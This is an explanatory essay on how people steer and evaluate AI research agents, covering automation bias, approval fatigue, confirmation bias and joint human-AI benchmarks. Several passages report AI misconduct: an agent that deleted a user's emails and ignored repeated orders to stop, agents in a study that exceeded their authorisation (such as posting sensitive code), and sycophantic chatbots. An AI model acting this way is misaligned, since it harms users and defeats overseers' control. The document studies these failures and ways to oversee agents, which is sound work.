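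Google's figure shows that a company can have AI write most of its code and still have people involved in 88% of changes. It isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because Google counts changes to code, which can range from one line to a large new component, while OpenAI counts tasks within a band of difficulty. Google's figure also includes changes that a person helped write, which is different from steering an agent that writes the code. Because it covers only one point in time, it can't show whether the need for people is falling.

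Even where agents need less help per task, people may not steer less overall, because they move on to longer tasks. Agents finished 23% of OpenAI researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in March and 46% in October. A researcher who had moved up to four-to-eight-hour tasks by October would have seen a rate of 35%, so the longer work would have offset about half of the improvement. OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, although high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

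None of these records covers someone like the bus manager, who wants a report and has explained only part of what she needs. OpenAI's researchers can check whether an experiment ran or a program works, and they usually know what they are asking for, so agents may not come to need less help from her as they have from the researchers.

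## When does human intervention fail to help?

The bus manager can correct the brochure's range figure only if she notices that it is wrong. Suppose she has watched the agent open pages for six minutes while answering email, and every note so far has looked sensible. She reads the range, recognises the name of a large manufacturer and moves on. The error stays in the notes, and she may trust the finished report more because she watched the agent write it.

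### Errors that people read past

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. Anthropic measured something close to it before making automated screening the default in Claude Code. In a prepared coding environment, 1,053 paid testers approved or refused the agent's commands. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

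In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The article calls this approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve after clicking "approve" many times. Adding human review to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937.

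Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, and the testers weren't risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated screening. The two groups of users may have been doing different work.

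During a research run, the person gets few permission requests and mostly reads a record of searches, pages and notes, where errors are also easy to miss. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm worked with Microsoft's Magentic-UI. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

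In a second study, 12 participants judged finished answers using different summaries. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the gap is only weak evidence that the list helped more. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The bus agent's process would look reasonable too, since it searched for the range, found a figure and cited the manufacturer.

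In a survey of software practitioners reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42.1% said they sometimes cut back or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of limited time, fatigue or information overload. One interviewee described almost abandoning review under pressure to deliver.

Even a careful reader can be misled, because the visible reasoning may not show what produced the result. The bus agent might write that it chose the brochure for its recent date when it had just taken the first search result. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes finding out which steps a model took from finding out why it gave a certain answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier research indicating that a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer.

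### Bainbridge's irony and the loss of skill

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more an automated system can do, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the system's rare failures. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents. People who let an agent search, compare and draft get less practice at those tasks, so they become worse at judging whether the agent did them well.

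They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval as a training signal. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training rewards confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make the next reviewer's job harder.

The argument combines two effects that need different remedies. Anthropic measured a decline within a session, which a break might reverse. A loss of skill over months would require practice to repair, and there is less evidence that it happens to people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. That study doesn't show that the writers would later be worse at supervising an agent. The bus manager, who rarely buys buses, may have no skill to lose. She may instead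 never learn enough about batteries to recognise a bad figure, a problem that Mitchell and colleagues also raise.

They propose six kinds of remedy.

| Remedy | Example | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The person records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation | Anchoring on the agent's answer |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together | Fatigue from constant prompts |
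| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation plants known errors and counts how many the reviewer catches | Fading attention that nobody notices |
| Training and exercises | People regularly do the task without AI | Loss of skill |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts | Tiredness |
| Role design | Reviewers have the expertise to judge the work and don't benefit from approving it | Approval out of self-interest |

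Mitchell and colleagues draw these from earlier research and add a few of their own, but don't test them on agents. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can at least measure attention. As the paper acknowledges, such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

Several of the remedies need an organisation with staff to rotate and train, but the bus manager could use the first one by herself. If she writes down the range the longest route needs at fifteen below zero before the run, she can compare it with the brochure's figure.

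### Steering towards what the person already believes

Attentive people who step in can still make the result worse. In IDRBench, scores fell in 19.9% of cases when agents could ask questions, even though the simulated user always had a clear goal. Real people can also be wrong about the facts. If the manager believes that electric buses fail in the cold and tells the agent to find out how badly they fail, the agent will find accounts of failures, and she will take them as confirmation.

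*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. When people wrote their own search terms, the terms leaned towards what they already believed, with modest correlations of 0.13 to 0.34. The bias was mostly unintentional. Of the people who searched for the health effects of a food or drink they had chosen, only 8% said they wanted to confirm a belief.

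In one of the studies, each of 774 participants read ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed in the direction of their queries, by about half a standard deviation for nuclear energy, gas prices and crime rates, even though the answers also mentioned the opposing view. In a smaller study, a second search did not weaken the link between people's earlier and later beliefs. Steering more often may not help either if every message starts from the same assumption.

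An agreeable chatbot can increase people's confidence without giving them any new information. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

p(h | d0, d1) ∝ p(d1 | h) × p(h | d0).

Here h is a hypothesis, d0 is what the person already knows and d1 is the chatbot's reply. The formula works if d1 comes from the world. But if the person mentions a favoured hypothesis, h*, and the chatbot picks an example that fits it, the person updates on evidence chosen by assuming h* was true.

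As an example with invented numbers, suppose the manager thinks cold is equally likely to cut the range slightly or severely. The chance of a report of a stranded bus is 80% if the effect is severe and 20% if it is slight. She says she suspects a severe effect, and the chatbot samples its example as if she were right. She then has an 80% chance of reading about a stranded bus, which raises her belief in a severe effect to 80%; otherwise, her belief falls to 20%. On average it rises from 50% to 68%, whether or not the effect is severe. If she had said she suspected a slight effect, her belief in that would have risen by the same amount. Across many people these shifts cancel out, so the group gets no closer to the truth while its members become more certain.

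Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, then received another example from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. If someone guessed that the numbers go up by two, a chatbot instructed to confirm guesses might offer 8-10-12. When examples were chosen independently of the guess, 29.5% of participants found the rule. Only 5.9% found it with the chatbot's default behaviour, similar to the 8.4% with the confirming chatbot, and participants' confidence increased.

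Unlike this chatbot, a research agent retrieves existing documents, some of which may contradict the user. But the user's messages affect the agent's search terms, and therefore which documents it finds. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), an earlier experiment, found that people wrote longer and more expressive queries to a conversational system than to a keyword search engine, which gives an agent more of the user's opinions to carry into its searches. Tests of report alignment would miss the resulting bias, because a report that follows the manager's mistaken belief may still match her request.

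### Agents that don't stop and agents that don't ask

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had an agent called OpenClaw running on a Mac mini at home with access to her email. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, she asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting them anyway. Screenshots described by Willison (2026) show her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then writing "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" over the next three minutes. The agent carried on, and Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and ended its processes. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

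Yue blamed the size of her inbox. When a conversation outgrows the amount of text a model can take in, the software compresses it, which is called compaction. She said her instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but compaction removed it when she used the real one. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but may have missed one.

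Compaction may explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it kept going after new orders to stop. The software may have held the orders in a queue, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. Ending the process works in either case, while an order typed into a chat works only if the model receives it and complies.

Yue at least saw what was happening. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill, tested how often agents go beyond what the user authorised in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts sensitive code there from the user's account. The researchers deliberately left such actions technically possible.

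Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs across four models. Completing the task did not indicate good conduct, since 19.1% of completed runs included an unauthorised action. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference. On matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary work pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%).

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. That claim is too strong, because they built the tasks from cases in which agents had already overstepped, and everyday work may contain fewer situations that lead agents to do so. But the test may also miss some oversteps, because it counts only the unauthorised actions listed in advance for each task.

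Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, the software around it, reasoning effort and the type of task. This doesn't prove that asking made agents overstep less, since the tasks that prompt a question may differ in other ways. The simulated user refused every unauthorised action that an agent proposed, but an agent could still ask about one thing and overstep on another. Real people would probably approve some of the proposals that the simulated user refused.

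### What the 2024 meta-analysis found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before research agents became common. The experiments contained 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Martech Zone gives the effect as a Hedges' g of −0.23, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

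The comparison here is with whichever partner did better alone, so a team can outperform the person and still count as worse if the AI alone did even better. Later papers sometimes misstate this result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, for example, write that teams did worse than either partner alone.

The effect also varied by type of task. According to MIT Sloan (2024), human-AI combinations often fell short in making decisions but showed more promise in creative work. They also did better when people working alone outperformed the AI. When the AI was stronger, giving the person the final decision tended to lower performance. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) illustrates this with the detection of fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73% of the time. To improve on a stronger system, a person has to know when to overrule it, and someone who is worse at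 the task is usually worse at judging that too.

The experiments predate current agents, so the −0.23 does not estimate the effect of steering research agents today. Later evidence fits the pattern better than it fits the average. In Anthropic's test, the software was far better than the person at spotting dangerous commands, and the person added almost nothing. In Ye and colleagues' small test of difficult searches, participants with graduate-level knowledge helped the agent much more than those with middle-school-level knowledge. The bus manager knows more than the agent about her mountain pass and probably less about batteries, so she is more likely to help by explaining the route than by overruling a calculation.

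### Whether better interfaces repair the failures

Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that people fail because their tools are bad, and that clearer displays would fix the problem. But they argue that explanations can be wrong, and that they depend on the attention that supervising an agent wears down. Some of the studies above tested fixes directly.

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed the task's requirements with check marks, stated the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged answers with this display and with the ordinary one. When they correctly identified an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. But overall accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. When participants missed an error, their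 average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.64 with the ordinary one. The researchers suspect that green check marks beside requirements the agent had not really met contributed to this higher confidence. Many participants also did the task themselves in a browser, which may have hidden some of the new display's benefit.

Attempts to correct biased searching worked better. Leung and Urminsky asked some participants, before they searched, to consider how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs. This cut the gap between people who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks from 1.67 points to 0.87. Changing the answers required no effort from the user. People who got balanced answers from a chatbot about age and mental ability ended up with different beliefs from those who got narrow answers, and found the answers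 just as useful and relevant. The study does not show that the new beliefs were more accurate. A research agent could do something similar by searching for evidence against the manager's view whenever she states one.

Letting people set rules in advance might reduce approval fatigue. Yan (2026) tested this approach in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" beforehand for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

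The group with rules saw fewer prompts, 10.9 instead of 18, but blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. Participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask," so most decisions came back to them during the day. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. The three designs differed in several ways, so Yan cannot say which feature caused the weaker protection.

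People who approved every action did much better in Yan's study than in Anthropic's experiment. The published figures imply that they blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. One likely reason is that more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, and supervising the agent was the participants' only job. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and met one dangerous command among many harmless ones. The bus manager's situation is closer to theirs, because nearly every note she reads is true.

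## Should the human's help count as part of the system's performance?

Suppose the transport manager notices the brochure's range figure at minute 6 and corrects the agent, which then delivers a report with the right range for January. Without her correction, it would have delivered the wrong one. A tester could accurately record a success for the manager and agent together or a failure for the agent alone. People who argue about which result to publish often want to know different things.

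### Three questions behind one score

"How well does the system perform?" can be a question about what the AI can do, what a person can achieve with it, or who deserves credit for the result.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | Who might ask |
|---|---|---|
| What can the AI do? | Runs without human help | A developer deciding whether to let the agent work overnight |
| What can a person achieve with it? | Runs with a stated kind of user, interface and time limit | A school district choosing a product |
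| Who deserves credit? | A record of who contributed what, and a rule for dividing the credit | A journal or an employer |

A performance score cannot determine how to divide credit between the manager and the agent. If neither could have found the right range alone, removing either one turns success into failure. By that measure, each accounts for 100% of the result, and their shares add up to 200%. Dividing the credit therefore requires a judgment about what is fair, as well as knowledge of what happened.

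People who work with an agent may not know how much they contributed. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. For each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Participants did not know this, and they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half later rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their explanations. The agent argued honestly for its option, so some participants may have found it convincing. Even so, their accounts would be a poor basis for dividing credit between them and the agent.

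### How the choice of measure reverses a ranking

Alder and Birch are two invented research agents that each handle 100 requests like the bus manager's. Alder searches thoroughly but makes little use of corrections. Birch makes more mistakes when working alone, but it shows its assumptions and adjusts well when a user objects. The table shows how many requests end in a correct report.

| Condition | Alder | Birch |
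|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 70 | 55 |
| With an experienced user who spends 20 minutes per request | 75 | 85 |
| With a first-time user who spends 20 minutes per request | 71 | 62 |

Alder does better than Birch when working alone or with a beginner, but Birch does better with an experienced user. In a company with both kinds of user, Birch produces more correct reports than Alder only if at least 48% of the users are experienced.

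The ranking also depends on how much time people have. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together ("centaur" is an older nickname for such a team). The project page for their work, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, writes the result as

Y = f(K, L),

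where Y is the team's performance, K is the amount of computing and L is the number of minutes of human time. The AI alone scores f(K, 0) and the person alone scores f(0, L). If an experienced user adds the same amount with every minute up to 20, Alder scores 70 + 0.25L and Birch scores 55 + 1.5L. The two are equal at 12 minutes. Someone who can spare five minutes per request should choose Alder, and someone who can spare 15 should choose Birch.

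Birch also gains 30 points from its experienced user, compared with Alder's 5, but the gain is a poor measure of quality. A third agent that scored 20 alone and 55 with help would gain 35 points and still produce the fewest correct reports. Deep Cognition likewise gained a lot from steering but still ended up slightly behind Gemini.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal with real workers in *CollabSkill*. They recruited 93 people through the freelance site Upwork and randomly paired them with agents for tasks matched to their occupations. Three of the agents, which run in a text terminal, also did the study's 165 tasks alone. Two AI graders scored the finished files from 0 to 100.

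| Agent | Score alone | Rating with workers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 79.4 | 69.6 |
| Codex | 78.0 | 71.3 |
| Claude Code | 77.2 | 74.8 |

Only the rankings are comparable between the columns, because the second column is a cautious estimate of the agent's contribution after allowing for the worker's skill, and the rankings are completely reversed. The ranking with workers looks fairly solid, since removing any single worker from the data left Claude Code ahead of Codex and Gemini CLI last. The ranking of agents working alone is less certain, because about one point separates each agent from the next and public benchmarks of agents working alone don't exactly reproduce it. Of the three benchmarks that Shao and colleagues list, Codex leads on two and Gemini CLI on the other, though Claude Code trails Codex on all three, as it does in this ranking.

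The grading adds some doubt because two of the three systems being compared, Gemini CLI and Claude Code, did the grading, while Codex did not. Gemini CLI also wrote the scoring criteria. Shao and colleagues used two graders to limit any bias a grader had toward its own work, and in their checks the grades had a correlation of 0.72 with official scores.

The study also included Claude Cowork, which uses the same model as Claude Code but has a graphical interface for people who don't program. It received the highest rating with workers, 76.7. A joint score therefore describes the whole product, and a developer might improve it by redesigning the interface without changing the model.

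*CentaurBench* (Nagaraj, 2026) compared models' skill at doing tasks with their skill at advising on them, without using human participants. In one condition, a strong model did each of seven work tasks itself. In the other, it wrote advice for a weaker model, which then did the task. On five of the seven tasks, the best model at doing the work was not the best at advising. On three tasks, the weaker model did better without advice than with advice from any of the models. These results show that skill at a task doesn't guarantee skill at helping someone else do it, but they may not carry over to human users, because a person can question or ignore bad advice more easily than a weak model can.

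### The arguments for counting human help

Joint results for the human and the system should predict ordinary use better than results for the system alone, because people usually work with these tools rather than leave them to run unattended. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, cite an Anthropic index that classed 52% of tasks as helping a person rather than replacing one. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) asks whether a score of 26% instead of 24% on a difficult exam matters to a user who wants help booking a flight. Brookings' *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* recommends trials with real users because benchmarks can't fully describe how agents behave.

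Solo accuracy is an incomplete guide to how accurately people and AI models work together. *ChatBench* (2025) compared the accuracy of people alone, AI models alone, and people using the models. Accuracy under the best AI-alone method differed from joint accuracy by an average of 10 percentage points. A formula that combined both solo accuracies predicted joint accuracy on individual questions with a correlation of 0.55 to 0.63, so it explained only 30% to 40% of the variation.

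The counterargument is that a joint result predicts performance only for similar people with a similar interface and a similar amount of time. Birch's score of 85 would mislead a school district whose staff had never used an agent. An agent's solo score may be the better guide when people mostly leave it alone, as OpenAI researchers who run several agents at once may have to.

Advocates of joint evaluation also worry that solo benchmarks encourage developers to build AI that replaces people. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argued that technologists, executives and policymakers already had excessive incentives to automate work. AI that does what people already do can replace them, which weakens their bargaining power, while AI that lets them do something new makes their work more valuable. Kulveit and colleagues add that benchmarks steer research, so repeatedly testing whether AI can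 beat a person at a task will produce systems suited to replacing that person.

This argument also assumes that benchmarks strongly affect what companies build and that joint benchmarks would lead them to build something different. The first assumption is plausible, but a company that can save a salary has a reason to automate regardless of what the leaderboard measures. The second is less certain, because centaur evaluations measure how much each extra minute of human time adds to performance. An employer who learned that Alder gains only a quarter of a point from each extra minute might conclude that the person isn't worth keeping. Employers can also use joint evaluation to identify the jobs that are easiest to automate.

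A related argument is that solo tests leave out some abilities, because nobody is there to answer the agent's questions or read its explanations. Kulveit and colleagues list asking questions, expressing uncertainty, adapting to a partner's goals and helping the partner learn. They cite research in which making a model as accurate as possible on its own could make the human-AI team less effective, because people found the model's behaviour harder to predict.

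Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, trace the problem to "black box" agents, which developers evaluate only by their final output. They want agents that reveal their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties in a form that people can work with. To illustrate, they imagine a world without open-source software, in which developers had trained coding agents to produce finished programs instead of readable source code. Programmers could run these programs but not help make them. Unger and Narayanan also want faster agents, because waiting 20 minutes for each reply turns collaboration into delegation. A benchmark that scores only the final report gives no credit for either improvement.

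Testers can measure some of these abilities without crediting the agent for human work. HiL-Bench, for example, scores the agent's questions. But without human participants, it is harder to test whether an explanation helps anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose three tiers of evaluation. They don't want to abandon solo tests, which they regard as answering a different question.

| Tier | Purpose | Earlier example |
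|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | Fast, cheap screening of basic abilities | ResearStudio on GAIA |
| Agent with a simulated person | Quick comparison of designs for collaboration | IDRBench |
| Agent with real people | Assessment before deployment, or a baseline for a new field | Deep Cognition with students |

The last argument for counting human help comes from safety testing. Developers test whether a model could help someone design a biological weapon or spread misinformation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that these tests in effect evaluate a person working with an AI, and that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the danger. It seems inconsistent to count human help when measuring how harmful a system could be but not when measuring how useful it is.

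Counting the human's help in one test but not in another is consistent if the tests measure different things. A misuse test measures how much more harm a person could do with the model than without it, so it has to include the person. Its result doesn't imply that the model could carry out the attack by itself. Similarly, a successful joint research project shows what a researcher can achieve with an agent, but not that the agent could do the research alone.

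### The arguments against

One objection to counting the person's help is that the score then depends on who the person is. Shao and colleagues compared each worker's result with the same agent's solo result. The quarter of workers with the highest estimated skill beat the solo agent 74% of the time, and the lowest quarter beat it 27% of the time. Part of that gap is built in, because skill was estimated from the same sessions. But user skill also made a large difference in Ye and colleagues' small test of difficult searches.

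One model can have many joint scores, because the score also depends on how the person uses the model. Kulveit and colleagues summarise research in which non-experts who asked a model for feedback on their own writing came closer to expert quality, while experts who let the model write for them got worse results.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that good experimental design can handle such differences. Testers can have the same person work under several conditions, describe who took part, and measure how well an agent adapts to different users. The centaur approach similarly makes the choice of person and the permitted training part of the test. For the bus agent, a tester might specify district employees who have never used it, working through the ordinary chat window for at most 20 minutes. Their score would be useful to another school district, but it would be a poor guide to what engineers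 could do with the same agent.

Testing with people is also expensive and hard to repeat. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges both problems and adds that many machine-learning teams have little experience designing experiments. Developers can rerun a solo benchmark whenever they change a model, but a study with people requires ethical review, recruitment and supervision, and its participants learn from one session to the next. The developer may also replace the model before the results appear.

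The payments can be modest. Shao and colleagues paid $20 per completed task and offered $200 in bonuses, which comes to about $7,900 for 386 sessions with five agents, not counting software, staff time and ethical review. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that testing a new model with engineers on a regularly updated set of about 50 tasks would cost around $10,000. Long research projects would cost far more, because each would take days of an expert's time. The tiers reduce the total by reserving such studies for systems close to release, but a developer who tests a dozen versions of an agent each week must still choose among them using solo or simulated runs.

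Another objection is that the person may supply the answer without appearing to. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, and a helper who recognises the right answer says "no, try again" after each wrong one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success within three attempts is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The helper has nearly doubled the score without contributing any facts or search terms. The graduate-level participants may have helped Deep Cognition partly in this way.

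Rejecting wrong answers is legitimate help if real users can do it too. A programmer can often see that a program doesn't run. The bus manager would notice if a report left out the mountain pass, but she might not recognise the correct winter range among three plausible figures. A fair test gives the helper only the knowledge a real user would have. Shao and colleagues' study comes close to this, because the workers knew their own fields but could not see the graders' model solutions.

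Critics can also object that counting human help makes it easier to exaggerate what agents do by themselves. Anthropic's index reports the longest tasks that people complete successfully in real sessions with its models, but Kulveit and colleagues note that those people choose suitable tasks, correct mistakes and do some of the work themselves. A reader who assumed that a model could finish tasks of that length alone would overestimate it. If a company publishes only the joint result and doesn't describe the help, readers cannot correct for it.

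However, excluding human help wouldn't prevent exaggeration. *What will be left for us to work on?* warns that the public tends to see higher benchmark scores as a sign that agents will soon take everyone's jobs. A solo score also isn't always free of human help. The solo agents in Shao and colleagues' comparison worked from instructions that an AI researcher had carefully written, while the workers wrote their own prompts. Someone usually also chooses the task, states the goal and supplies the files. Testers can set that help in advance and describe it, but they can't remove all of it. The disagreements over credit for scientific discoveries are often about the same kind of undisclosed help.

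The case for testing agents without human help is strongest when the aim is to assess risk. An agent that works overnight, or one of several that a person runs at once, may have nobody watching when it does something harmful. To judge that risk, developers need to know what the agent can do and tends to do on its own. Some build this into their safety rules. According to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Anthropic's policy treated systems with even "low-level autonomous capabilities" as posing significantly higher risk. A score that includes the user's corrections could hide the behaviour that such a rule is meant to detect. Similarly, Kulveit and colleagues accept that self-driving cars need rigorous tests of their own, even though people supervise fleets and take over when the system reaches its limits.

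*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues the opposite, that safety should be judged by the joint reliability of the person and the AI. If an agent makes a dangerous error in 5% of runs and the reviewer misses 10% of those errors, only 0.5% of runs end in harm. The paper adds the condition that the person's errors and the AI's must not be strongly correlated. If the agent's errors look sensible to the reviewer, the reviewer may miss most of them.

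In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, testers refused only 13.6% of them. At that rate, an agent that issued such a command in 5% of sessions would still get it approved in 4.3%, so the risk with human review would be almost the same as without it. A developer who wants to rely on a human reviewer has to measure how often reviewers catch the agent's errors, and also has to know the agent's risk without a reviewer, in case one is absent.

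### Where the arguments conflict

Several of these arguments seem opposed only because they address different questions. Joint results can be the best predictor of what the bus manager will get, and solo results can still be the best evidence of what her agent might do while she is asleep. Variation between users is a fair objection to joint scores as a measure of the model, but a measure of what the district's own staff can achieve should vary with the user.

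A study can also measure the AI's performance both with and without human help. Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with real programming problems and four groups: people alone, AI alone, people working alongside the AI in real time, and people who delegate to it and return later. Besides speed and quality, the researchers would record when people wrongly accepted or rejected the AI's suggestions, and test people's unaided skill before and after. Such a study could show that a tool improves users' work now but leaves them less able to supervise it later, which neither a solo score nor a single joint score would reveal.

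The arguments do conflict when a developer can afford only one kind of test. The money for a few dozen sessions with people could pay for many more solo runs, which might reveal a rare and dangerous failure. Solo runs should come first if the agent can send money or delete files unsupervised. If it only reads sources and writes reports for a waiting user, the developer will probably learn more from sessions with people.

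They also conflict over which result a leaderboard should list first. Haupt and Brynjolfsson, like Kulveit and colleagues, want joint results to have more influence because they hope to change what developers build. Someone who expects agents to need less and less help, or who welcomes automation, has little reason to share that aim. Better measurements won't resolve this disagreement, because it is partly about what AI should be for.

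Unger and Narayanan see benchmarks as only one way to bring about the change. They accept that automation is sometimes good, and report that a small but growing number of businesses have turned to collaboration after disappointing attempts to automate. If that continues, customers may start asking for joint results to learn what their own staff can do with a product.

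## How can the human's contribution be measured separately from the AI's?

To measure what the transport manager added to a steered run, a tester needs to repeat the task twice, once with the agent working alone and once with the manager working alone. The report from the steered run does not separate their contributions, even if it is correct.

### Three conditions and two gains

The basic design is to measure average scores on comparable tasks done by the AI alone (A), the human alone (H) and the two jointly (J). J − A is what the person adds to the agent, and J − H is what the agent adds to the person.

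Suppose the district's staff and an agent handle 100 requests in each condition. The invented results below differ only in how the staff steer.

| What the staff do | Staff alone (H) | Agent alone (A) | Joint (J) | J − H | J − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often overrule the agent's calculations | 50 | 72 | 66 | +16 | −6 |
| Explain local conditions | 50 | 72 | 81 | +31 | +9 |

In the first row, joint work produces 16 more correct reports than staff working alone, but six fewer than the agent working alone. A study that compared joint work only with staff working alone would miss that the district would do better using just the agent. In the second row, joint work produces more correct reports than either staff or the agent alone, which is called complementarity.

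Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, state the definition in terms of errors. If L is the average error on a set of tasks with known answers, complementarity holds when

L(joint) < min{L(human), L(AI)}.

In the second row, the error rates are 50% for the staff, 28% for the agent and 19% for both together. The condition holds because the joint rate is 9 points lower than the agent's.

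Many studies leave out a condition, as Ye and colleagues did when they tested Deep Cognition without a human-alone group. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested humans alone, an agent alone and the two together on programming tasks. Forty-five students and recent graduates each did two tasks with GitHub's Copilot agent and two without it, and no one did the same problem both ways. They passed 18.89% of the tasks alone and 31.11% with the agent. The agent passed 0.67% by itself, so J − H was 12.2 points and J − A was 30.4.

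The gain over the agent comes partly from how Luo and colleagues chose the problems. They accepted a type of problem only if a standard model solved at most 5% of 20 examples and no leading model solved more than 10% of ten. They also added tedious work to slow down people without an agent. The models date from July 2025, and Luo and colleagues expect agents to learn to do some of these tasks alone. The benchmark therefore shows that complementarity is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary programming.

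In an extra condition, a researcher stepped in only for procedural failures and gave no help with the problem itself. The agent's pass rate rose from 0.67% to 2.89%, so keeping the agent running accounts for little of what the human and agent achieved together.

### The person's time as a cost

Complementarity is a yes-or-no result that ignores how much effort the improvement took. Ferrario and colleagues therefore subtract a cost:

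net gain = gain over the better partner − λ × c.

Here c is the amount of resources the interaction uses, for example in minutes, and λ is the smallest improvement per minute that an organisation considers worthwhile.

In the second row of the example, suppose steering takes 20 minutes more per request than letting the agent work alone. The gain is 0.09 correct reports per request, or 0.0045 per minute. If the district sets λ at 0.003 per minute, the net gain is 0.09 − 0.06 = 0.03, and steering is worthwhile. If it sets λ at 0.006, the net gain is −0.03. Two districts could reasonably make different choices based on the same results, so a claim that steering is efficient means little without the value of λ.

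Ferrario and colleagues give the example of a forensic examiner who compares voices with the help of a recognition tool. The two usually agree, so working together improves accuracy only slightly. Each extra round takes up scarce expert time, and the examiner has to document it well enough to withstand cross-examination, so the laboratory can reasonably decide not to pursue the small gain.

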